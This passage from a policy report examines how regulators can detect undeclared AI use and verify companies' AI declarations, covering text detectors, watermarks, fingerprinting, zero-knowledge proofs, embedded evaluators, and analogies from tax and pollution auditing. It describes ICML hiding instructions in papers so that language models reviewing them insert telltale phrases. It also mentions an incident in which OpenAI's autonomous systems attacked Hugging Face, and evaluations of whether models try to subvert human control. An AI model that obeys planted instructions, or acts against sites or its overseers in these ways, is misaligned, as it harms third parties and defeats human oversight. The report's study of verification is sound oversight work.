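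Detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text. Pangram 4 detected 71% of the AI texts in a set of non-English samples, and an open detector detected 36%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that high scores largely disappeared after software reworded the text.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low for a confident "AI" label, but about ten times higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident labels. Definitions of AI text also differ. One benchmark counts a human text as AI prose even if a model changed only 2% of its words, whereas Pangram requires heavier editing. An authority would have to decide how much AI editing a law covers before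 it could say how often a detector is wrong.

Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classified 108 as human.

Watermarks avoid some of this uncertainty because the AI company adds them on purpose. *The Feasibility of Topic-Based Watermarking on Academic Peer Reviews* (2025) describes the usual method, in which software sorts possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list and nudges the model towards the green ones. If half of all words are green by chance, a human text of 200 words will contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. But only someone who knows the lists can run the test, and it can't detect text from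 a model whose developer added no watermark.

The organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers that told any language model reading them to include certain phrases in its review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that most of the models tested beforehand complied over 80% of the time, and that the method exposed banned AI use in about 1% of reviews. The 1% is a minimum, since some models did not follow the instructions. A person checked every flag. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) explains that such a method produces few false alarms because the phrases are chosen at random, so a human reviewer would use the right one only by coincidence.

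Provenance data, which records how someone made a file, also gives only a minimum estimate of AI use. Some coding tools add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to a program's history. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that many ordinary ways of coding with AI leave no such line, and that routine cleanup can erase it.

If a company openly runs a chatbot but won't say whose model it uses, an official can try fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its usual behaviour rather than by an added mark. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes one method that asks eight questions and infers the model's version from the answers, and another that distinguishes five vendors' models by their wording with 97% accuracy. Such results may not carry over to new cases. A method in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), based on how services count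 the units of text in a prompt, was perfect during development. It could measure only half of the new cases, and among those it recognised only half of the true matches.

Most of these techniques work only on AI-written text. A CV ranker produces a score that the applicant never sees, so an applicant who receives only a standard rejection letter has no AI output to analyse.

### Test applications

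Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ in one respect, such as the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that Kline and colleagues extended this method to thousands of US employers in 2022. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the method to 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs for each.

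To detect AI rather than discrimination, an official would need a difference between applications that affects software's choices but not people's. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* (2026) suggests one. The official could send an employer pairs of equally good applications, with one in each pair written by a model that AI evaluators favor, and check whether the employer kept choosing that one.

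This would take a lot of applications. For example, suppose an employer using AI interviews 15% of the favoured applicants and 10% of the others. By a standard calculation, an official would need nearly 700 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few employers could receive that many without noticing the test. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that two recruitment platforms gave inconsistent match scores to identical applications, which would make a real preference even harder to detect.

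Even a clear result from a paired test wouldn't prove that an employer used AI, because human recruiters may also like polished prose. These tests are therefore better for examining a known tool or a large group of employers than for accusing a particular employer.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Some AI use leaves no evidence that outsiders can access. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use general chatbots without their employer's approval. The recruiters' colleagues may be the only other people who know about this use.

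Rejected applicants often don't know enough to complain, as in New York. Public reports also cover some companies more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with company filings, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms because they depend on media coverage. An authority that relied on media reports would keep returning to the same few companies and rarely visit a medium-sized employer.

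A whistleblower can reveal how a company uses its software, which a scan can't show. For example, a recruiter could report that the team never opens an application scored below 60. But an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the employer could easily guess who in a small HR department made the report. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. There don't seem to be any figures on how many undeclared systems such reports have exposed, or how many reports were wrong.

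### When most flags are wrong

Suppose an authority tests 10,000 firms for undeclared AI, using a test that flags 80% of the firms that have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those that don't (its specificity). The share of flags that are correct depends on how common undeclared AI is among the firms.

| | If 20% of firms have undeclared AI | If 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with undeclared AI | 2,000 | 200 |
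| Correctly flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 25% |
| Firms the test misses | 400 | 40 |

The test is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many innocent firms that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber all the guilty ones. An authority that fined every flagged firm would then be wrong three times out of four, so a flag should lead to a question or an inspection. The ICLR conference uses detectors this way, to help senior reviewers find suspicious papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the conference won't base decisions on detectors alone.

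Testing flagged firms a second time can reduce false flags. If the authority ran another test with the same error rates on the 650 firms flagged in the second column, about 153 would still be flagged, 84% of them correctly. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. The two behavioural rules that Canale and Soulis tried wrongly flagged the same four harmless programs, so applying one after the other would have removed none of these errors.

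A test that is too weak to accuse individual firms can still give a decent estimate of the total. If *f* is the share of firms flagged, the share with undeclared AI is

(*f* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

With 650 flags, *f* is 0.065 and the formula correctly gives 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on knowing the error rates. If the test actually flagged 6% of innocent firms instead of 5%, there would be 748 flags, and the authority would estimate 3.3%. It would therefore need to measure the error rates on firms like those it oversees, and nine harmless programs on one computer are far too few for that.

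### Estimating what no list contains

An authority with two incomplete lists of AI systems can estimate how many systems are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the usual example of catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then counting how many animals in a later catch have tags.

Suppose a register lists 120 AI systems, procurement records list 80, and 30 systems are on both. Procurement records therefore include 30 of the 120 registered systems, or a quarter. If they include a quarter of all systems, the total is

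*N* = 120 × 80 / 30 = 320

The two lists together contain 170 different systems, so about 150 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of systems is roughly 240 to 390.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes being on one list doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other. Big, expensive systems are probably more likely both to go through formal procurement and to be noticed by whoever fills in the register. Suppose there are 100 large systems, with 60 in the register, 45 in procurement records and 27 in both, and 700 small ones, with 60, 35 and 3 respectively. The totals are still 120, 80 and 30, so the formula still gives 320, but the true number is 800.

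An official who knew the size of each system could do the calculation separately for large and small systems and get 800, although an estimate that depends on three matches would be very uncertain. An official who had only the totals could not detect the mistake from them.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If agencies built 40 of the 120 registered systems themselves, those 40 could never appear in procurement records. The estimate for purchased systems would then be 80 × 80 / 30, or about 213, and the official couldn't use the two lists to estimate how many agency-built systems were missing. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the official misses five because the register uses a product's name and the invoice uses a reseller's, the estimate rises from 320 to 384.

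*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents' actions whose true number was known. When logs lost records independently, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained that number. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the three logs couldn't record at all, only 19% did. The intervals were barely wider, so nobody looking at the output would have noticed that they were unreliable.

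In a later experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the systems that relayed two of the logs, so both lost records at the same time. With only those two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the database's final state, which didn't pass through the relays, raised that to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. The results suggest that an overseer should combine lists that fail for different reasons, such as vendors' customer lists and employees' reports, rather than two lists that the same IT department compiled.

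The two Android scanners flagged 603 and 1,366 apps, with 546 in common. The overlap suggests a total of about 1,509. But both scanners look inside the app, so both miss AI that runs only on a server. The estimate is therefore closer to the number of apps with visible traces of AI than to the number that use it.

### From presence to influence

An official may be unable to prove a breach just by showing that an employer has a CV-ranking tool, because New York's scope test and the EU's exemption can both depend on how much the tool's output influences the decision.

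*Applied and Filtered* (2026) distinguishes a hiring tool's behavior from the outcome of the whole hiring process. It follows candidates through the stages of recruitment at a public employment agency. A ranking tool could be badly biased but have no effect because recruiters ignore it, or its scores could almost entirely determine who is hired.

Recruiters who mostly interview people with high scores aren't necessarily influenced by the scores. The scores and the recruiters' choices may both reflect the same qualifications, in which case the recruiters would have chosen much the same people without the tool. For the same reason, recruiters who rarely overrule a score may not be relying on it.

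Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff gives better evidence. If the tool recommends everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 70 should be almost equally qualified. Suppose recruiters interview 50% of those just above the cutoff and 15% of those just below it. The recommendation is then the most likely explanation for the gap, provided there are enough applicants near the cutoff and nothing else changes there. A cooperative employer could run a more reliable test by hiding the scores of a random half of applicants and comparing recruiters' choices between the two halves.

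The simplest case is a tool that removes applicants before a recruiter sees them. Access logs showing that nobody opened the rejected applications would be strong evidence that the software rejected them. The employer or its vendor holds those logs, so the official needs their cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

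## How a declaration about AI can be verified

Once an overseer knows about an AI system, it can start checking what the company says about it. A statement such as "We use model A to score loans" contains several claims that need different evidence. Someone can verify which model produced a score by repeating the computation or proving it. Electricity use and cloud bills provide evidence of the location and scale of the computing. The system's purpose and the work of its human reviewers depend on people, so the evidence comes from files, logs and interviews. The claim that no other AI is involved covers everything the company does, and no method fully proves it.

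| Claim | Method | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A produced this output | Rerunning the model | Model file, inputs and settings | Easy for small models, harder for large language models |
| | Statistical test | Queries, plus a trusted copy to compare | Usable now, but misses some changes |
| | Hardware attestation | A signed report from the chip | On sale, but impractical for the largest models |
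| | Zero-knowledge proof | A fingerprint of the model and a proof for each output | Prototype; at least 70 times the normal GPU time |
| It runs here, at this scale | Cloud records | The cloud provider's usage and billing data | The data exist |
| | Power sensors | Equipment at the data centre | Experimental |
| It serves only this purpose | Documents, logs, interviews | Company files and staff | Ordinary audit work, but needs judgement |
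| A person reviews its output | Logs, planted errors, interviews | Internal records and staff | Ordinary audit work |
| No other AI is used | Purchase and network records, on-site access | As much as possible | Can find other AI but can't rule it out |

### Documents, logs and levels of access

In a document audit, an official asks for the files behind the declaration, such as the technical documentation, the supplier's contract and the record of changes to the model, and checks whether they agree. For example, a vendor's assessment might describe a tool that only formats CVs, while its user manual has a chapter on score thresholds for candidates. The official can also pick a few important statements and ask for the data behind them, such as the raw test results for an accuracy figure. But the company wrote most of these files, and a consistent set of false ones would pass the audit.

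Logs are harder to fake because software writes them as events happen. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An official can test whether the entries are correct by tracing them to the matching loan decisions, and whether the log is complete by starting with loan decisions and looking for the matching entries.

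A company can also make its log hard to alter without detection. Each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the entry before it, and the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every night. If someone changes last week's entries, hashes recomputed from the log will no longer match the ones the outsider holds. This method cannot reveal events that the software never recorded.

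How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. With query-only access, an auditor can submit 1,000 made-up loan applications and see which ones the system refuses, but can't see why, or whether the same system handles real customers. Internal access adds the model's weights, training data and intermediate calculations, so the auditor can rerun the model and look for the causes of a refusal. On-site access also lets the auditor talk to staff, inspect monitoring systems and observe everyday work. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query-only access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

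Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

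Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it carries out on-site evaluations, but the argument seems right. An evaluator can have a model's weights and still know nothing about the company that developed it. For instance, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download those models, but an evaluator can't learn from the download how DeepSeek monitors its own use of its models.

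Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can see the documentation and data for a high-risk system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

### Testing which model answers

A customer who pays to use model A over the internet sees only the answers, and the company running the service could save money by substituting a cheaper model. A statistical test can detect this if the tester has a trusted copy of model A. The tester sends the same prompts many times to both the service and the copy, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than they would by chance.

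In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested whether commercial services offering Meta's Llama models were running the original versions. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median 77% chance of detecting various changes to a model. They found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. These differences don't prove fraud, because a service may have compressed the model to run faster or introduced a bug. The test also fails if a service recognises the tester and sends only the tester's prompts to the real model.

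Recomputation avoids the guesswork. The company records the input, output and settings, and a checker with the same model runs the input again and compares the outputs. With a large language model, the outputs may not match exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result slightly. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations that tolerate such differences. A checker repeats the calculations and compares the fingerprints, which takes a fraction of the computation needed to generate the text. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

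That result is excellent, but the checker needs the model's weights, which a frontier developer will not give to customers and may not give to a regulator.

### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation lets a chip vouch for the software it runs. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for checking its signatures.
2. When the system starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and, in some designs, of the model it loads.
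3. The auditor sends a random number, so that the company can't replay an old report.
4. The chip signs the hash together with that number.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The hash only identifies the software, so somebody must also have inspected the software to know what it does.

Attestation adds little computing time. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the chip's protected mode slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and larger models by almost nothing. But the benchmark only covered models of up to 70 billion parameters. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop on verifying AI development, current versions of the technology are typically unsuitable for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

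A more serious problem for oversight is that the company under inspection often owns the machine. Attestation relies on the manufacturer's keys staying secret, and it gives limited protection against someone who can open the computer. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys needed to forge attestations. The noze blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's security guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation is therefore decent evidence when the threat is a careless company or a remote hacker, but weaker evidence when the threat is a determined owner, unless someone seals or guards the hardware.

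### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each output, the company then computes a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

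Until recently this was far too slow. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Then on 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company developed with academic collaborators and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

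| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

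Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one proof system had handled this 400-billion-parameter model before FlashProve, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second, so it needs about nine seconds for 1,000, although the hardware may not have been the same. The parameter count makes the result look slightly better than it is, since the model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token. A model that used all 400 billion would probably take much longer.

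The proof system could also contain mistakes. The team proved its security properties in Lean, a proof-checking language, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. No one has formally verified the prover, the program that produces the proofs. That should matter less for catching false claims, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whatever program produced it, but a faulty prover could leak information about the model's weights.

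An overseer doesn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses another model for a share *s* of its answers, and an auditor demands proofs for *n* answers chosen by lot. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the substitution rate *s* is 1%, 300 proofs give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. For answers of about 1,000 tokens, FlashProve would need about 47 minutes on one chip to produce those proofs. To have the same chance when the rate is 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 proofs, which would take nearly eight hours. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to a company's GPU costs. The company would have to submit hashes of all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked, since otherwise it could replace substituted answers with genuine ones afterwards.

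### Records from cloud providers

When a company rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider has records of which chips the company rented, where and for how long, usually without seeing its code. For this reason, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators use cloud providers as intermediaries.

These records are best at setting an upper limit. Suppose a developer declares that its model falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and its cloud provider's records show one million hours on chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at full speed, the chips could have done no more than

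10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Lower-precision arithmetic might double that, but the total would still be under the threshold. The official doesn't need to know how efficiently the developer used the chips. But the limit applies only to one cloud account, so the developer could have done the rest of its training with another provider or on its own machines.

Cloud providers aren't always independent of AI developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. An official could compare the providers' records with power use, since researchers have begun to identify types of AI work from the electricity that chips draw. These measurements are noisy, so they are poor evidence about a particular model but also less likely to expose trade secrets.

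### A bank that declares one model and a human reviewer

Suppose a bank declares that model A scores its loan applications and that a person reviews every refusal. It receives 40,000 applications a year and refuses 12,000. (The figures are invented.)

| Part of the declaration | Logs | Attestation | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A produced the scores | Yes, if rerunning A gives the recorded scores | Yes, for the attested server | Hardly, since staff see only the score |
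| Every application went through A | Largely, if the log matches the loan ledger | No | May reveal exceptions |
| Someone opened every refusal | Yes, or at least someone's account did | No | Weak evidence alone |
| The reviewer really considered it | Partly, from time spent and decisions changed | No | Partly, from how reviewers explain decisions |
| No other AI was involved | No | No | May reveal some |

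The bank's first claim can probably be checked without advanced cryptography. Credit models are often small, so an official with the legal power to see model A can pick 300 decisions at random from the loan ledger and rerun them. The sample should come from the ledger rather than A's log, because the log might omit loans that another model decided. If the bank won't hand over the model, it could provide a zero-knowledge proof, which is more practical for a credit model than for a chatbot. In 2020, Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a decision tree on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds.

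The human review is harder to check. If the logs show that reviewers kept refusals open for a median of 20 seconds, few can have read much of the file. Staffing is another clue. At ten minutes each, 12,000 reviews a year take 2,000 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works, so a bank with a single part-time reviewer can't be doing them properly.

An official could also test the review by planting errors. With the knowledge of the bank's senior management, the official adds 50 sound applications, wrongly marked as refusals, to the review queue. The review works if reviewers catch 45 of these errors, but it's mostly a formality if they catch only four, regardless of who the log shows clicked "confirm". Interviews can then help explain why reviewers missed errors. They may lack the time or authority to overrule the score, or they may trust it too much.

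### What a proof leaves out

Cryptography can show that a declared model produced an output, but it can't rule out that an undeclared model was also used. The bank could prove that model A produced all 40,000 of its scores and still run an undeclared fraud filter that removes applicants before they reach A. It could also have a language model summarise each applicant's bank statements and feed the summary to A. The proof would still be valid, because A did produce the score from that input.

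A proof also does not establish the system's purpose. The same weights can draft a letter or rank job applicants, and a proof that they produced the text is equally valid in both cases. An official would have to read the prompts to tell how the system was used, and a zero-knowledge system can hide those too.

There are ways to narrow the first gap. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, outlined a proposal in which computers would answer challenges about the contents of their memory, or prove that they had erased it, as a basis for showing what a data centre is doing. If such methods worked, an inspector could account for the computers in a building, but would still miss any chatbot that the bank's staff used on their phones.

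A regulator could instead make undeclared output useless. For example, the bank's loan system could record only decisions that have a signed score from model A. Another model could then not replace A's score without leaving a trace, though it could still influence the inputs or the reviewer. Beyond that, the overseer needs either the methods for finding undeclared AI, such as purchase records and whistleblowers, or people inside the company.

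### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

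Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions, and a company can use these to remove most of the reasons for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. Anthropic did this with METR's November study of AI-assisted research.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors:

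- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

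In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Transluce also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't "employee-like". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff, decides whether to grant their requests for further access, and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined and give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

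The limits on talking to staff may weaken verification the most. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor limited to approved documents and employees can check what the company declared but is less likely to learn what it left out. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

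Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some findings depend on another declaration by the company under assessment, though the rule is defensible because an employee may be wrong and a formal confirmation is easier to hold against the company later. The best safeguard is that Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

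### Whether the assessors are independent

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, although the companies supply computing and access. METR discloses, however, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given.

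Amodei had compared the assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges's last point is the main weakness in that comparison, since a bank can't make its supervisor leave. Anthropic was also free to refuse testing by a leading British AI safety institute, and in September it declined to submit its latest model, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

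Gyges's "No" still seems too strong. In its November reviews, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to its own warning threshold, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR's independence has so far depended on its staff's integrity and Anthropic's continued goodwill, and an overseer can't count on either with the next evaluator and developer.

### Secrecy and cost

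Companies object to verification because it can expose secrets. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to withhold evidence from an overseer who can keep it confidential.

The chair of the UK House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on AI-assisted research. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that confidentiality didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing the report with the committee privately, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

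Byrne's argument is more persuasive. Anthropic says it worries that competitors would learn from the report, but giving the committee a confidential copy wouldn't make it public. The company could reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can protect the document, but that would be a reason to agree on a reading room or a technical adviser. Some assessments avoid this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

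Technical methods can partly address the objection. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined described audits in which the developer doesn't hand over its model and the auditor doesn't reveal its test questions. These methods work best for questions that can be defined in advance, and less well when an assessor is looking for unforeseen problems.

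The cost of verification is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A frontier developer could easily afford a study like METR's, but sending a similar team to every vendor of CV software would be impractical. A small vendor's claims are usually simpler, though, and an official could rerun a sample of its scores and read its sales material in a few days. The vendor's main expense would be keeping usable logs, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems anyway.

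## What tax and pollution reporting show about self-declaration

Tax offices deal with far more small businesses than any AI authority will, and they accept most returns without checking them. But they also audit some at random, which shows roughly how much people leave out. Researchers can compare the pollution a factory reports with instrument measurements. Nobody seems to have checked AI declarations as thoroughly, so tax and pollution reporting offer the best evidence on when self-declaration works.

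### Income that someone else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited.

Danish employers, banks and other third parties report about 95% of income directly to the tax authority, and auditors found almost no evasion on that income. Taxpayers left out roughly 40% of the income that only they were responsible for reporting. Total evasion was only about 2% of income because so little income is self-reported.

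Danes evaded a lot where they could, so the low total is weak evidence that they are unusually honest. Having self-reported income predicted evasion much better than age, sex, marital status or church membership did.

The following year, the authority wrote to some taxpayers before they filed. It told some that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the people who received the letter would be. Both letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the certain audit had the larger effect. People who had been audited the year before also declared more. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed third-party-reported income, which had almost no errors left to correct.

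The American figures follow the same pattern. *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (Johnson, Rose and Rosenbaum, 2024) groups income by how visible it is to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

| Who tells the IRS about the income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| A third party, which also withholds the tax (mostly wages) | 1% |
| A third party, without withholding | 6% |
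| Hardly anyone except the taxpayer (for example, sole proprietors) | 55% |

The IRS (2024) estimates that taxpayers pay 85% of all tax voluntarily and on time. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion they didn't pay on time for 2022.

The percentages come from audits of 2014–2016 returns, and the 2022 totals mostly assume that people reported their income as they did then. Both include a statistical estimate of what the auditors missed. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, an update due in autumn 2025 is late, so these are still the latest figures.

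Third-party reporting may not explain the whole difference between 1% and 55%. A sole proprietor has to work out expenses and may take cash, which makes mistakes more likely and cheating easier, and the figures include both. A vendor's risk class belongs in the bottom row of the table because nobody else reports it. An overseer therefore shouldn't expect vendors to be as accurate as wage earners, though this doesn't mean that 55% of AI classifications are wrong.

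### Auditors whom the polluter pays

A third party is less useful if the company chooses and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. These plants normally hired a private firm to do the audit, and the experiment tested a reform of this system.

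To check the accuracy of the ordinary audits, the researchers had independent technical staff repeat some of the readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

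Some auditors probably never took the samples. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But there was very little oversight of the auditors' work, so they had little reason to fear either rule.

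The reform applied to a random half of the plants and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent staff repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

False "compliant" readings fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

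Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. Part of this drop comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit didn't rise significantly. The dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up most, which makes sense because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

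The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

New York's employers also choose and pay the auditors who examine their hiring tools. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on employers, and have someone recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios. That would probably make the published bias audits more accurate.

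It would do less about employers that publish nothing. In Gujarat, the reform made declarations more accurate but didn't lead more plants to file. Around 30% filed no audit in a given year, with or without the reform, even though the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. Some had closed or changed products, but plants that didn't file usually claimed that they weren't eligible. New York employers that publish nothing give much the same reason.

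### What American factories report

American factories have reported their own toxic releases since 1987. More than 20,000 facilities now send yearly figures to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Facilities can choose how to calculate those figures, and according to EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help*, the accuracy varies widely.

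Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' self-reported emissions with readings from EPA air monitors. The factories had reported large drops, but the monitors didn't always show similar ones.

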